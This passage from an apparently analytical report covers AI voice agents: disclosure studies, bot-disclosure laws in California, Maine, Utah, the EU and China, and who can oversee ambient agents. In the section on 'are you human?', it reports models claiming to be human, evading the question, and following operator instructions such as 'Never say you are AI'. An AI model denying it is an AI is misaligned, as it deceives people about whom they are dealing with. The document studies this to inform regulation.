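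The buzz would also indicate only what produces the sound. Schneier and Raghavan want it on all synthesized voices, including the one used by the woman from the first section, who types into a clone of her old voice. She would sound like a robot even though she chose every word. A soundboard call would have no buzz because it plays recorded speech.

### When someone asks "are you human?"

Disclosure on request is useful only if people ask and the agent tells the truth. *RealityTest* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), examined both conditions. In a survey of 503 UK adults, 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a person or an AI, usually in customer service. The researchers then gave 784 people from 49 countries imaginary conversations and asked what they would say next to find out whether they were talking to an AI.

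Only 31% of the replies included a direct question about whether the speaker was an AI. Some instead included questions about the speaker's life or a task that an AI might fail. Another 37% contained no clear attempt to find out, even though that was the point of the exercise. Direct questions were rarest in the scenarios that involved deception, where the answer mattered most. On a dating site, for instance, asking a real person whether she is a bot could end the conversation.

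The researchers tested six speech models by playing them recordings of people's direct questions. Each model had a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, but no instruction about disclosure. The models said they were AI between 10% and 57% of the time. Otherwise, they claimed to be human or gave an evasive answer. How the person phrased and spoke the question accounted for 37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model accounted for 10%. A caller who gets a vague reply may therefore get a clearer one by rephrasing the question.

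Whoever deploys a model can make it much less honest about being AI by adding one sentence to its instructions. The researchers tested this on the three speech models and three text models that disclosed most often. When the instructions gave only a role, disclosure rates ranged from 52% to 78%. Adding "Never say you are AI" reduced them to between 3% and 27%.

Gausen and colleagues had found much the same in an earlier set of tests, which included 42,000 spoken cases. Telling a text model to be a 20-year-old woman called Jane could cut disclosure from nearly 100% to under 50%. Even with an instruction to always disclose when asked, disclosure stayed below 25% when another instruction told the model to hide that it was an AI. GPT-4o disclosed more often in speech than in text in these earlier tests, but all four models that *RealityTest* tried in both forms disclosed slightly less often in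 speech. *RealityTest* used different questions for speech and text, which may partly explain this.

Wynne's *Is This a Bot?* tested eight leading language models. All eight concealed that they were AI when the operator told them to, and seven claimed to be human without being told to if it helped with their task.

"Yes, I'm an AI" is strong evidence that the speaker is an AI, because hardly any person would say it, but other answers are weak evidence that the speaker is a person. The most honest speech model in *RealityTest* failed to disclose 43% of the time. If a real worker never says she is an AI, a reply without a disclosure therefore multiplies the odds that the speaker is a person by 1/0.43, or about 2.3. If the agent is instructed to conceal that it is an AI and discloses only 3% of the time, the odds hardly change (1/0.97, or about 1.03). A flat denial may be somewhat better evidence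 of a person than an evasive reply, but these figures combine the two.

Gausen and colleagues argue that developers should train the model to be honest about whether it is human, so that a deployer can't remove that honesty with a one-sentence instruction. The model could still play a role, answering yes to "Are you my maths tutor?" but not to "Are you a human?". This training would not protect people who never think to ask, such as a father who believes he is hearing his kidnapped daughter.

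### Should people know if it puts them off?

The basic argument for disclosure is that people can't choose whether to deal with a machine if they don't know they are dealing with one. Our patient might not want to describe her bowels to a company's software, however well it works. AISI adds that people who don't know may share sensitive information too freely or trust advice too much. They also lose time. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling "real estate assistant" raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) describes a radio host in Brisbane who talked for several minutes to "Daniel", who was selling property, before realising he was an AI.

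The argument against disclosure is that it may lead people to reject something that would have helped them. In the study by Luo and colleagues, chatbots sold as well as proficient workers until customers learned they were chatbots and judged them less knowledgeable. A patient with the same prejudice would be better off not knowing that a voice was synthetic if knowing made her hang up on good instructions to fast, eat breakfast and lose her appointment.

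The field experiments support this argument less than they appear to. Luo and colleagues measured sales, and a customer who turns down a loan has not necessarily lost anything. Borrowers who find it easier to refuse a debt collector may be better or worse off, depending on what else they need the money for. Jabarian and Henkel come closest to measuring a benefit to the listener, since their applicants wanted jobs. In their experiment, an openly artificial interviewer did better than a human one, and only one applicant in twenty left its interview.

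The two sides disagree most about patients who refuse because they misjudge what the software can do. A defender of silence would say that such a refusal doesn't reflect what the patient really wants, which is to be ready for her procedure. But the hospital could correct her mistake and still leave the decision with her by telling her that its nurses wrote the instructions. The hospital also can't tell in advance which patients have misjudged the software and which simply want to talk to a person.

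*Justification for AI Use* (Grabe and Lübke, 2025) is a registered trial of this kind of explanation with 8,000 customers of a large technology company. An AI would phone all of them to arrange an appointment, and half would also hear why an AI was calling, for example because it could offer an earlier date. The registry lists no results yet.

Offering a human alternative would reduce the conflict, because a patient who dislikes machines could still get her instructions. But the choice can also hurt the people it is offered to. In the hiring experiment, applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes a model based on the same data, in which employers who treat the choice as a clue to ability leave weaker applicants worse off than if interviewers had been assigned at random. A hospital has no such reason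 to judge its patients, but it could put them at a disadvantage in other ways, for instance by making anyone who asks for a nurse wait until the following week.

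## Laws that require a bot to identify itself

Several governments now require companies to disclose that a voice agent is software, but the requirements apply in different circumstances. California's 2018 bot law applies when a company intends to mislead people about this. Maine's 2025 law and California's new AB 1609 apply when a reasonable person might mistake the software for a human. Utah's general rule applies when somebody asks. The European Union's AI Act requires disclosure in any conversation with an AI system unless it is obvious that the system is artificial.

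Suppose an insurer's voice agent phones a woman at home to sell her home insurance. The agent calls itself Claire, sounds human and quotes accurate prices. It never mentions AI, and the woman never asks. Whether the insurer has broken a disclosure law depends on where she lives.

| Law | Trigger | Who has the duty? | Who enforces it? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Intent to mislead, in order to sell something or sway a vote | Anyone who uses a bot online | Public prosecutors | $2,500 per violation |
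| Maine, 2025 | The technology may mislead a reasonable consumer | Anyone who uses it to trade with consumers | The Attorney General | Set by the state's Unfair Trade Practices Act |
| California, AB 1609, from January 2027 | A reasonable person is likely to be misled | Businesses with over $500 million in revenue | Public prosecutors | $5,000, then $10,000 for each further violation |
| Utah, general rule | A clear question from the customer | Suppliers in consumer transactions | The Division of Consumer Protection | $2,500 per violation |
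| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Any direct interaction, unless the AI is obvious | Providers of AI systems | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Intent to mislead

California's 2018 law, SB 1001, is the oldest of these laws and the hardest to violate. According to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, it forbids using a bot online with the intent to mislead someone about its artificial identity, but only if the user also means to deceive that person about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable.

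The insurer is hiding that Claire is software, but Claire's prices are accurate. The insurer could argue that it misled the woman only about who was speaking, not about what she was buying. A prosecutor might answer that "I'm Claire" is also part of the content of the communication.

California's bot disclosure law probably doesn't cover an insurer's automated call over an ordinary phone line. *Business and Professions Code section 17940* (Public.Law, 2019) defines a bot as "an automated online account" whose actions are all or substantially all not those of a person. "Online" means appearing on a public-facing website, web application or digital application. A voice on an ordinary phone line has no account and doesn't appear on any of these. The insurer's software may use the internet to place the call, but the definition depends on where the bot appears. LexBlog also reads the law as limited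 to online communications. A call through a messaging app might be covered, since the agent could have an account there.

In 2025 California legislators considered a much broader bill, AB 410. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) describes a version covering any automated account or application that a reasonable person could take for a human. These bots would have had to identify themselves at first contact and answer truthfully if anyone asked. The committee's analysis discussed lifelike voice bots at some length. The bill failed in the state Senate's appropriations committee.

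The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, had argued that requiring every bot to disclose that it is a bot would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In its view, a chatbot can carry the speech of the people who wrote it. The committee agreed that this is true of a program that recites prepared answers, but thought it less true of one that generates its words with a language model. It relied partly on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who suggested that technology may weaken the link between a machine's output and a human speaker's rights. Whether a disclosure law is constitutional may therefore also depend on who chose the bot's words. The committee added that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules, and that the bot could still say anything once it had identified itself.

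SB 1001 avoided much of this dispute by targeting deception. Epiq's *California online bot law* reports that individuals cannot sue under SB 1001, and that fines under the state's unfair-competition law can reach $2,500 per violation.

### A reasonable person's mistake

The Maine Legislature's *Required disclosure of use of artificial intelligence chatbot* (2025) forbids using a chatbot "or any other computer technology" in trade in a way that may mislead a reasonable consumer into believing she is dealing with a human being, unless the business tells her clearly and conspicuously that she is not. Nobody has to prove what the business intended. The definition of a chatbot includes "aural communications", so the law covers phone calls, and it applies to businesses of any size.

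If the woman lives in Maine, the insurer has almost certainly broken the law, even if Claire didn't fool her. The test is whether Claire may mislead a reasonable consumer. The *Model State Law*, a template from the American consumer group Public Citizen, has a similar test and makes the practice unlawful "whether or not any consumer is in fact misled".

Maine's statute doesn't specify when the notice must be given, so it may allow late disclosure, which reduced sales less than early disclosure in the experiment by Luo and colleagues. However, a notice given after the customer has agreed to buy is hardly conspicuous.

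The phrase "any other computer technology" creates a different problem. CompliancePoint's *Maine's New AI Transparency Law* says the law can cover soundboard systems. But a person operates a soundboard, so a notice that the consumer "is not engaging with a human being" would be at least partly false. A more accurate notice would say that a person is answering with recordings, which isn't quite what the statute requires.

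#### AB 1609

The governor of California signed AB 1609 on 28 September 2026. The law applies from 1 January 2027 to businesses with more than $500 million in gross annual revenue in the US. The full text, in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), defines a customer service chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and helps existing or prospective customers with the sale or delivery of goods and services.

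The act prohibits a business from ever representing that such a chatbot is a human. The business must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person is likely to be misled. The disclosure must be in the medium the chatbot uses to interact with the customer, so on the phone it must be audible.

If Claire told the woman "I'm a real person", the insurer would break the first rule even if nobody could believe it. It is less clear whether a human first name alone counts as a representation. If Claire sounds as human as the better voice clones, the second rule would require a large insurer to disclose that Claire is a bot.

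An insurer's lawyers could argue that the act does not protect a woman who has never bought anything from the insurer. The act protects customers who live in California and says that residence "refers to the customer's account address", and she has no account. A court would probably reject this argument because the act's definition of a chatbot expressly mentions prospective customers.

AB 1609 does not protect our colonoscopy patient, because it exempts hospitals when they communicate about care, scheduling, billing and many other matters. Another California law, AB 3030, covers AI-generated messages to patients. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a message needs no AI disclaimer if a licensed provider has read or reviewed it. A live call seems unable to qualify for that exemption, because nobody can review a voice agent's sentences before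 the patient hears them.

#### Fifteen minutes to reach a person

The rest of AB 1609 covers customers who want a human. During business hours, a customer must be able to ask for one by choosing a menu option, using a common command or just saying so. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect her within 15 minutes, or give her an appointment within one business day. It must also try to keep any later wait under 15 minutes and the total under an hour.

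These are targets more than guarantees, because a business satisfies the "good faith" requirement if it uses commercially reasonable standards designed to achieve compliance. A business that plans its staffing sensibly may still keep some people waiting for 40 minutes. The rules about identity don't allow this leniency.

District 9 of the Communications Workers of America, a union that represents call-centre staff, sponsored the bill. In a letter reproduced in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Customer service chatbots* (2026), the union argued that automated systems trap people in loops and cut them off, which can endanger their health or their jobs. It also wanted to protect its members' work. On disclosure specifically, the committee added the argument that AI chatbots can deceive customers even when the business does not intend to.

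The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Customer service chatbots* (2026) says of chatbots that "everybody hates them". The evidence for this is mostly surveys of what people say they want. In one Ipsos survey that the Assembly committee cites, 88% of respondents preferred to talk to a human and 77% found chatbots frustrating. People may answer such questions with their worst experience in mind. Most of Jabarian and Henkel's job applicants picked the AI interviewer when they had a real choice, though an applicant who wants to start an interview has different needs from a customer with a billing error.

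Business groups had three main objections:

- **Cost.** The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition, said that an early draft imposed infeasible duties and forced online companies to open phone lines.
- **Haste.** InternetWorks, a trade group, said that time limits would push agents to hurry instead of solving the problem.
- **Fewer AI tools.** InternetWorks also warned that offering a chatbot to even a few users could trigger duties towards everyone, so companies would fall back on help pages and forums.

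The legislature addressed much of the first objection. The early draft had capped a single hold at five minutes and had no good-faith standard. The final act does not require companies without phone support to add it, and it excludes services that offer a free version. The second objection still has some merit, though a busy company can offer an appointment the next day instead of rushing.

The third looks weak given the act's final wording. The act requires any large business that offers customer service to provide a human, whether or not it has a chatbot, so a company can't escape the duty by scrapping its chatbot. The act could even make chatbots more attractive, because when the software solves a customer's problem, staff have one fewer customer to reach within 15 minutes.

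### A direct question

The Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) requires a supplier that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction to say so if the customer makes "a clear and unambiguous request" to find out whether she is dealing with a human or AI. Spending 20 minutes probing the speaker's knowledge of fishing tackle, as Seth's customer did, doesn't necessarily count as such a request.

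Utah's law requires a company to disclose that its bot is a bot only when someone asks directly. This suits people who know what they want to ask, but most replies in AISI's *RealityTest* contained no direct question. A Utah company can therefore stay silent in most conversations and still comply. When someone does ask, many current systems can't reliably meet the requirement, given that models in the same study often gave evasive or false answers.

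Utah has a stronger rule for licensed and state-certified occupations that its Department of Commerce regulates. A professional who provides services through generative AI must disclose this without being asked, at the start of a spoken conversation, if the interaction is high-risk, for example because it involves medical advice or the collection of health data.

The insurer would probably not have to identify Claire as a bot under either rule. The general rule uses the definition of a consumer transaction in an older Utah law, which excludes insurance, and the state's Insurance Department, not its Department of Commerce, licenses insurance agents. If Claire were selling solar panels instead, the general rule would apply, but Claire would not have to disclose being a bot until the woman asked.

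The statute's safe harbour also protects a business from action over disclosure if its AI clearly identifies itself at the start of the conversation and throughout it. Otherwise, the state's Division of Consumer Protection can impose a fine of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can make the business give up the money it earned. Under a separate provision, a business accused of breaching consumer law can't defend itself by pointing out that generative AI made the offending statement, so the business is responsible for the statement even if the AI caused it.

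### Any conversation, unless the AI is obvious

Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act makes disclosure the default. An AI system that interacts directly with people must tell them it is an AI unless there is a justification for not doing so. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026. It falls on the provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it or uses it under its own name, and the provider must build disclosure into the design. Placing the duty there is sensible because a company that deploys somebody else's model can easily instruct it not to disclose.

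Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a system should make an explicit spoken statement at the beginning of a call, such as "This is an AI-powered assistant". A distinctive tone can help but isn't enough alone, and neither is a vague reference to an "assistant". The hospital that opens its calls with "This is an automated assistant" might want to mention AI explicitly.

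One notice at the start is usually enough, but each new person who interacts with the system must get one. Periodic reminders are likely to be necessary where people are at greater risk of being misled, and the Commission's examples include insurance and health advice. The system must also disclose that it is a bot whenever someone asks about its nature or seems confused about it.

Under the Commission's guidelines on Article 50(1), AI agents must also disclose the person on whose behalf they act. This is the first rule in this comparison to cover the principal as well as the artificial speaker. Claire would have to name the insurer. A patient's agent that phones a clinic to book an appointment would have to say that it is an AI and which patient sent it. But Article 50(1) itself requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI. The guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court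 of Justice could read the article more narrowly.

The guidelines also cover calls that involve both a person and an AI. Article 50(1) doesn't apply when a worker uses AI to help him communicate, because he is still the one talking to the customer. But the possibility that a human could step in doesn't excuse an AI from disclosing, so a supervisor who watches four AI-led calls at once doesn't legally make them human conversations.

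In the EU, Claire's failure to disclose that it was artificial would be unlawful unless this was obvious. The insurer would have little chance of showing that it was, because the Commission limits the exception to cases with "almost no doubt left" for an average member of the audience, and a cold call can reach anyone, including elderly people.

### What the tests assume about listeners

Applying legal terms such as "may mislead", "likely to be misled" and "obvious" requires evidence about how people judge voices, and the results vary with the experiment. Listeners judged 58% of voice clones to be human in the study by Lavan and colleagues, but Chinese-language listeners in the study by Li and colleagues judged AI systems to be human only 10% to 23% of the time.

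The first result would trigger AB 1609 even if "likely" meant more than half the time. The second would not, but "likely" can mean less than that. California courts in advertising cases have asked whether a significant portion of reasonable consumers could be misled, and 23% might qualify. Maine's "may" is an even lower standard. A European company couldn't use either study to argue that its AI was obvious, because even one mistaken listener in ten is too many to meet the standard of "almost no doubt".

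The researchers in both experiments also told people to look for machines. A woman whom Claire calls during dinner gets no such warning, and is more like the distracted Czech volunteers in the study by Malinka and colleagues. A company that tests its agent by asking a panel "human or AI?" will probably underestimate how many customers the agent fools. A better test would be to make ordinary sales calls and ask people afterwards who had phoned, although that question might make some of them suspect an AI.

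As AI sales calls become common, a company might argue that a reasonable person assumes any friendly stranger on the phone is software. The Commission rejects this argument in advance because knowing that AI agents exist isn't the same as recognising one, but American courts could still accept it. Better voices, however, will bring more agents under the "reasonable person" laws without changes to the statutes.

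The Commission counts a robotic voice as one sign that an AI is obvious. But it won't allow the exception to disclosure for obvious AI where the public includes children, elderly people or others who would be less likely to recognise it. The ring modulator that Schneier and Raghavan propose would therefore be a poor substitute for a spoken notice on a consumer phone line in Europe.

These laws do little for human workers whom customers mistake for machines. They require AI systems to identify themselves, so a customer might infer that a caller who doesn't is human, but that inference is safe only if most callers obey the law. The California Senate Judiciary Committee mentions a proposal by two US senators that would go further by requiring contact-centre agents to disclose their location and whether they are AI.

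### Robocall law

The insurer's most serious legal problem in the US may be the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 rather than any bot law. The Act restricts calls that use an "artificial or prerecorded voice". In 2024 the FCC ruled that this includes AI-generated voices (MS Law Group, *FCC Makes It Official*). Sales calls of this kind generally need the recipient's written consent. If the woman never gave it, Claire's call is illegal even if it opens with "I'm an AI", and the woman can sue for $500.

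Consent protects people before a call and disclosure during it. A woman who agreed on a website in March to receive calls can't tell from that agreement what is speaking when one comes in June. Federal rules already require prerecorded calls to give some information about the business behind them, including a phone number. This helps her find out who the call is on behalf of, but not whether a person is talking to her.

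The FCC (2024) proposed to fill that gap by defining AI-generated calls and requiring callers to disclose the AI at the start of each one. More than a year later, it had not adopted the rule. The agency had meanwhile turned to deregulation. Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling* reports that in October 2025 the commissioners voted unanimously to propose simplifying or eliminating several robocall rules, and that they were considering changes to the phone-number requirement.

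An older California rule about telephone machines is stricter in one respect, because it requires a person to introduce the machine. Before an automatic dialling device plays a recorded message, a live person must say who is calling, ask whether the person called agrees to hear the message, and tell them if it uses an artificial voice. But the rule was written for recordings, and Claire composes each sentence during the call, so it is doubtful whether "prerecorded message" describes what the woman hears.

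### Marks inside the audio

Some laws require a mark on synthetic audio, either in addition to a notice to the listener or instead of one. Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output in a form that software can read. A provider might hide a watermark (a pattern too faint to hear) in the sound or add a label to the file's metadata. The provider must also make a detection tool available.

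A watermark can help an investigator determine whether a recording of Claire is synthetic. It doesn't help the woman during the call, because she can't hear it. The Commission therefore says that a hidden mark can't replace the notice that Article 50(1) requires. A spoken notice can inform her during the call, but anyone who edits the recording can cut it out.

The marking duty also has an exception for content that people consume immediately and nobody stores. The exception applies only when marking isn't technically feasible and people know that the content is artificial. An unrecorded phone call might qualify, but many call centres record all their calls.

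Another of the Commission's exceptions covers the woman from the start of this report who types into a clone of her old voice. Realistic speech in a particular person's voice normally needs a mark to show that a machine is speaking. Software that turns a disabled person's own words into speech doesn't need one, even if it uses a customised copy of the person's voice, because it doesn't change their meaning. The EU has in effect exempted the woman because she chose the words, even though a computer makes the sound.

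New systems have had to meet the marking duty since 2 August 2026. According to Reed Smith's *Always read the label*, providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December. Paul Weiss' *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* gives 2 February 2027 as the deadline for making different companies' watermark detectors work together.

China's labelling measures, in force since September 2025, require providers of services such as voice synthesis to add a spoken notice or a distinctive rhythm at the beginning, end or another suitable point in the audio. Providers must also put a hidden label in the file's metadata. The rhythm in the national standard spells "AI" in Morse code, which helps only listeners who have learned what it means. The European Commission does not accept tones alone, which seems wiser for conversations with the general public.

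Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, have their own rules. California requires a notice if a reasonable person would take the companion for a human. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also give a reminder at least every three hours. That interval makes sense for someone who talks to a companion all evening, but a ten-minute call about insurance would end long before a reminder was due.

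### Enforcement and federal override

The size of a fine matters less if nobody finds out about the violation. A listener who believes that Claire is a woman has no reason to complain, so regulators are least likely to hear about the most successful deceptions. Utah's general rule is especially hard to enforce because an investigator needs to know both what the customer asked and what the agent answered. A recording would show both, but the company usually holds it.

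Only public prosecutors can enforce AB 1609, so individuals can't sue. A single $10,000 penalty is 0.002% of the revenue of the smallest business the act covers. The act doesn't say whether each call is a separate violation. If it is, 10,000 undisclosed calls could cost a business almost $100 million, so the act's deterrent effect will depend largely on how courts count violations. In the EU, the 3% limit on fines exceeds the fixed €15 million limit once a company's turnover passes €500 million. Anyone there with grounds to suspect a breach can lodge a complaint.

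There has been little time to bring cases under the newest laws, because AB 1609 is not yet in force and Article 50(1) has applied for only four months. But regulators have used older rules against calls with synthetic voices. In 2024 the FCC fined Steve Kramer, a political consultant, $6 million over calls to New Hampshire voters that used a clone of President Biden's voice. The fine was for faking the caller ID, so the case didn't depend on whether anyone had disclosed that the voice was AI-generated.

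Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard that would override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, and California enacted AB 1609 nine months later. A company that phones people across the US has to follow each state's law unless Congress, a court or a valid federal rule overrides it. The insurer could do that most simply by having Claire say at the start of every call that it is an AI.

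## Overseeing voice agents in shared spaces

Overseeing a voice agent means being able to question it, stop it and find out afterwards what it did. On a phone call, the person holding the phone is best placed to question or stop the agent. Several people may be near an ambient voice agent, and some of them may not know it is there.

Suppose our patient sees a doctor before her procedure, and her sister joins them ten minutes late. An agent on the desk has been drafting the notes and can also speak. The doctor wonders aloud what time the patient should drink her second dose of laxative, and a pleasant voice from somewhere near the computer says, "Six in the morning." The table lists who might oversee this agent and what each of them would have to know.

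| Overseer | To question it | To stop it | To trace what it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user (the doctor) | That it is acting, and what information it is using | Which command or switch stops it | Where to find its history |
| A bystander (the sister) | That there is an agent in the room at all | What to say, or whom to ask | Whose agent it is |
| The deploying organisation (the clinic) | Which consultations went wrong | How to switch it off in every room | What it heard, said and changed |
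| A regulator | Which organisation deployed it | Whether the law allows an order to stop it | What records the organisation must keep |

The sister knows the least about the agent. The doctor switched it on, the clinic bought it, and a regulator can demand documents, but the sister may think the voice is a colleague on speakerphone. She could also be the only person to notice a mistake, if she has the hospital's letter in her bag and the number in it is four.

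### What these agents can do now

In homes, the best-known example is Alexa+, which according to Amazon has tens of millions of users. Someone says the wake word, "Alexa", once and can then keep talking while a blue light shows on the device. On some models with screens, a person facing the camera can also interrupt without the wake word, as Amazon's *How Follow Up Mode Works on Alexa+* explains. Alexa+ can recognise family members by sight and give each their own reminders. It can also buy a product as soon as the price drops below a level the user has set, even at 3 a.m. It can book travel too, according to *Your Echo smart speaker can now book your holiday* (Wilmot, 2026).

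Future devices may take more initiative. Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, describes a leak about a movable, screenless speaker that OpenAI reportedly plans to release in 2027. It may use cameras and personal data to act more proactively. *Jarvis* (2026) describes an agent that already joins group conversations without anyone addressing it. The agent reads the group's shared document, follows the discussion, and gives people a chance to correct a factual mistake themselves. If they don't, it speaks up and shows its source on a screen.

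People take wearable agents wherever they go. *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which have a camera and a voice assistant, have sold more than two million pairs. *VueBuds* (2026) describes earbuds with cameras that give replies only the wearer hears. In a car, everyone is close to the assistant, but the driver has usually set it up, and passengers in the back may not be able to see a light on the dashboard.

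Clinics mostly use ambient scribes, which are software that drafts notes. The rules about telling patients differ between England and California. In England, staff must announce a scribe at the start of a session and respect a refusal, but NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* says they don't need explicit consent when they use it for a patient's own care. Digital Health's *NHSE publishes fresh guidance on safe use of ambient scribes* (2026) reports that the UK's data regulator contributed to that guidance. The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) says a doctor in California needs explicit consent from everyone in the room at every visit, and a sign on the wall isn't enough.

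### An argument against relying on the ear

The case for giving people something better than their own hearing, or a single announcement, runs like this:

1. A person in the room can correct an agent only if she knows that one is acting.
2. Listeners can't reliably know this by ear.
3. A notice at the start misses people who arrive late, and people who heard it may forget it.
4. So oversight should not rest on hearing or on one notice.

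The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that people in the room should be able to correct the agent. Someone who thinks only the clinic should oversee the agent could accept the first three steps and reject the fourth.

The first premise is too strong, but a weaker version holds. Without knowing about the agent, the sister can correct what it says aloud but not what it does silently. She can say "The letter says four" without knowing or caring what said "six", just as people correct each other without asking who wrote the words. But if the agent also writes "6 a.m." in the notes or sends the patient a reminder, she hears nothing to correct. She also won't know that the clinic should check whether the same agent has given other patients the wrong time.

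Logs can't fully replace her knowledge, because they only help the clinic find a mistake later. That is soon enough for a wrong entry in the notes, which somebody can correct, but not for a patient who has already drunk the laxative at the wrong time. Somebody also has to read the logs, and a clinic with thousands of consultations will probably check only a sample and the ones people complain about. People are unlikely to complain about an agent they never noticed.

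At home, the device's owner controls the logs. Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs* explains that the account holder can review and delete the recordings. A visitor who wants to know what an Echo recorded her saying has to ask her host, who may already have deleted the recording.

The third premise is easy to accept for the sister, who wasn't there when the doctor announced the scribe. The Californian guide's sample script starts with "Before we begin", so a doctor who follows it has to remember to ask again when someone else comes in. The research on memory described earlier makes it likely that people forget such notices, but nobody has tested this with ambient agents.

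The doctor can simply tell the sister, which is a fair solution in a clinic, where one professional is responsible for the tool. Hosts have less reason to think of doing this. *Interdependent Privacy in Smart Homes* (2025) examined the privacy policies of major smart-home brands and found that those that mention bystanders tend to do so in obscure disclaimers that leave the responsibility with the owner and give almost no guidance on how to meet it.

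### What a guess by ear is worth

The second premise needs numbers. In the 2026 online game described in the section on telling voices apart by ear, players called 71.2% of AI voices and 35.9% of human voices AI. Suppose that a listener does equally well in daily life, where one voice in ten is AI. Of 1,000 voices, 100 are AI and 900 are human:

- She calls about 71 of the AI voices AI (71.2% of 100).
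- She also calls about 323 of the human voices AI (35.9% of 900).

That makes 394 voices that she calls AI, of which 71 really are, or about 18%. More than four out of five of her suspicions fall on a human being. In general, if p is the share of voices that are AI, H the share of AI voices she calls AI, and F the share of human voices she calls AI, the chance that she is right when she says "AI" is:

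Hp / [Hp + F(1 − p)]

| Share of voices that are AI | Chance that a voice she calls AI is AI | Chance that a voice she calls human is AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 1 in 3 | 50% | 18% |
| 1 in 2 | 66% | 31% |

Her judgement helps a little. When one voice in ten is AI, a verdict of "AI" raises the probability that the voice is AI from 10% to 18%, and a verdict of "human" lowers it to 5%. Neither verdict is strong enough to justify interrupting a consultation to ask whether the voice is a machine.

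She could be more cautious about calling a voice AI. If she wrongly accused only 5% of human voices, but her sensitivity stayed at the players' level (a d′ of 0.92), about 34% of the voices she called AI would be AI. However, she would then miss more than three-quarters of the AI voices. Hearing a conversation instead of a clip doesn't change the result much. The players in the spoken Turing test by Li and colleagues recognised 83.6% of the machines and took 29.7% of the people for machines. If one voice in ten were AI, about 24% of the voices called AI at those rates would be AI.

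Software might do the listening for her. The detection program in Müller and Choong's study classified 94.5% of clips correctly. If it was equally accurate on both kinds of voice, about two-thirds of its alarms would be correct when one voice in ten is synthetic. That is far better, but they warn that such programs often fail on speech from systems they were not trained on.

#### Why a living room is not a listening game

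The game's error rates may not hold in a real room. Its players were volunteers trying to catch fakes, and they had replays and feedback to help them, so people at dinner would probably miss more AI voices than the players did. On the other hand, the game favoured difficult fakes. Half of its clips were fake, so someone who expects hardly any AI voices would mistake fewer people for AI than the players did.

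The biggest difference is that people in a room can usually see one another, so the patient won't wonder whether the sister sitting beside her is software. The calculation applies to voices without a visible speaker, such as one from a phone on the table, a radio or the next room. AI may account for much more than a tenth of those voices. The result depends heavily on that share, which nobody seems to have measured.

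A familiar device can also make the source obvious. A family that has owned an Echo for five years knows what is talking when a voice from the shelf announces that the pasta is done. The second premise is false for them, at least about that voice, but still true for a guest who hasn't noticed the speaker. The family's knowledge also has limits. An Echo can carry phone calls, so the voice it plays is sometimes a person's. The survey by Major and colleagues also showed that owners who recognise Alexa's voice often can't tell whether Amazon or an outside developer is behind what it says.

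None of this helps when an agent is silent, as most ambient agents are most of the time, because people have no voice to judge. *Overhearing LLM Agents* (2025), a survey of systems that follow conversations in the background, points out that such an agent may hear a lot of talk without needing to suggest anything.

### Lights that people don't see

Most devices rely on a light to tell people that a silent agent is active. This works only if the light comes on whenever the device is recording, and if people notice it and know what it means.

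Engineers have been fairly successful at checking when voice assistants send out audio. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, broke into the software of an Amazon Echo and decrypted its traffic. The device sent microphone audio to Amazon only while its light was on. The network traffic of the other assistants they tested fitted the same pattern, except for a Xiaomi speaker that seemed to upload some speech with its light off.

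Wang and colleagues surveyed 293 potential bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers of camera glasses in China. Only 41.3% of the bystanders and 35.3% of the wearers thought the small recording light was sufficient. Around four in ten in each group said it was too small or that people unfamiliar with it wouldn't understand it, and over a third said it couldn't be seen in bright surroundings. Wearers can also cover it up. When the researchers asked about extra kinds of notice, only 6.1% of bystanders felt the light alone would do, so support for the light depends a good deal on how the question is asked.

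The survey collected opinions about a light and did not measure how many people noticed one. Everyone in it had just seen annotated photographs showing where the light was and what it meant, which people on a train would not have. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) summarises a two-week diary study in which 15 wearers said that glare, distance and crowds could hide the light from others, though this is the wearers' impression of what other people saw.

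The closest thing to a measurement comes from *Pedestrian Detection with Wearable Cameras for the Blind* (2020), in which researchers showed people a video from the viewpoint of somebody walking past a blind person wearing a camera. When the camera was in a pair of glasses, 14 of 90 viewers (16%) agreed that it was easy to notice, compared with 78 of 90 (87%) when it was a GoPro. A device that only listens should be even harder to notice, because a microphone has no lens.

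Spoken commands have incidentally alerted bystanders to devices that are listening. *VueBuds* cites a finding that bystanders don't recognise a tap on smart glasses as the start of a recording unless they also hear a verbal cue. Similarly, saying "Alexa" in a kitchen tells everyone else there that a machine is listening. Alexa+ needs the wake word only once per conversation, and Jarvis doesn't need one at all. These changes make the agents more pleasant to use, but they also remove notices that bystanders used to get.

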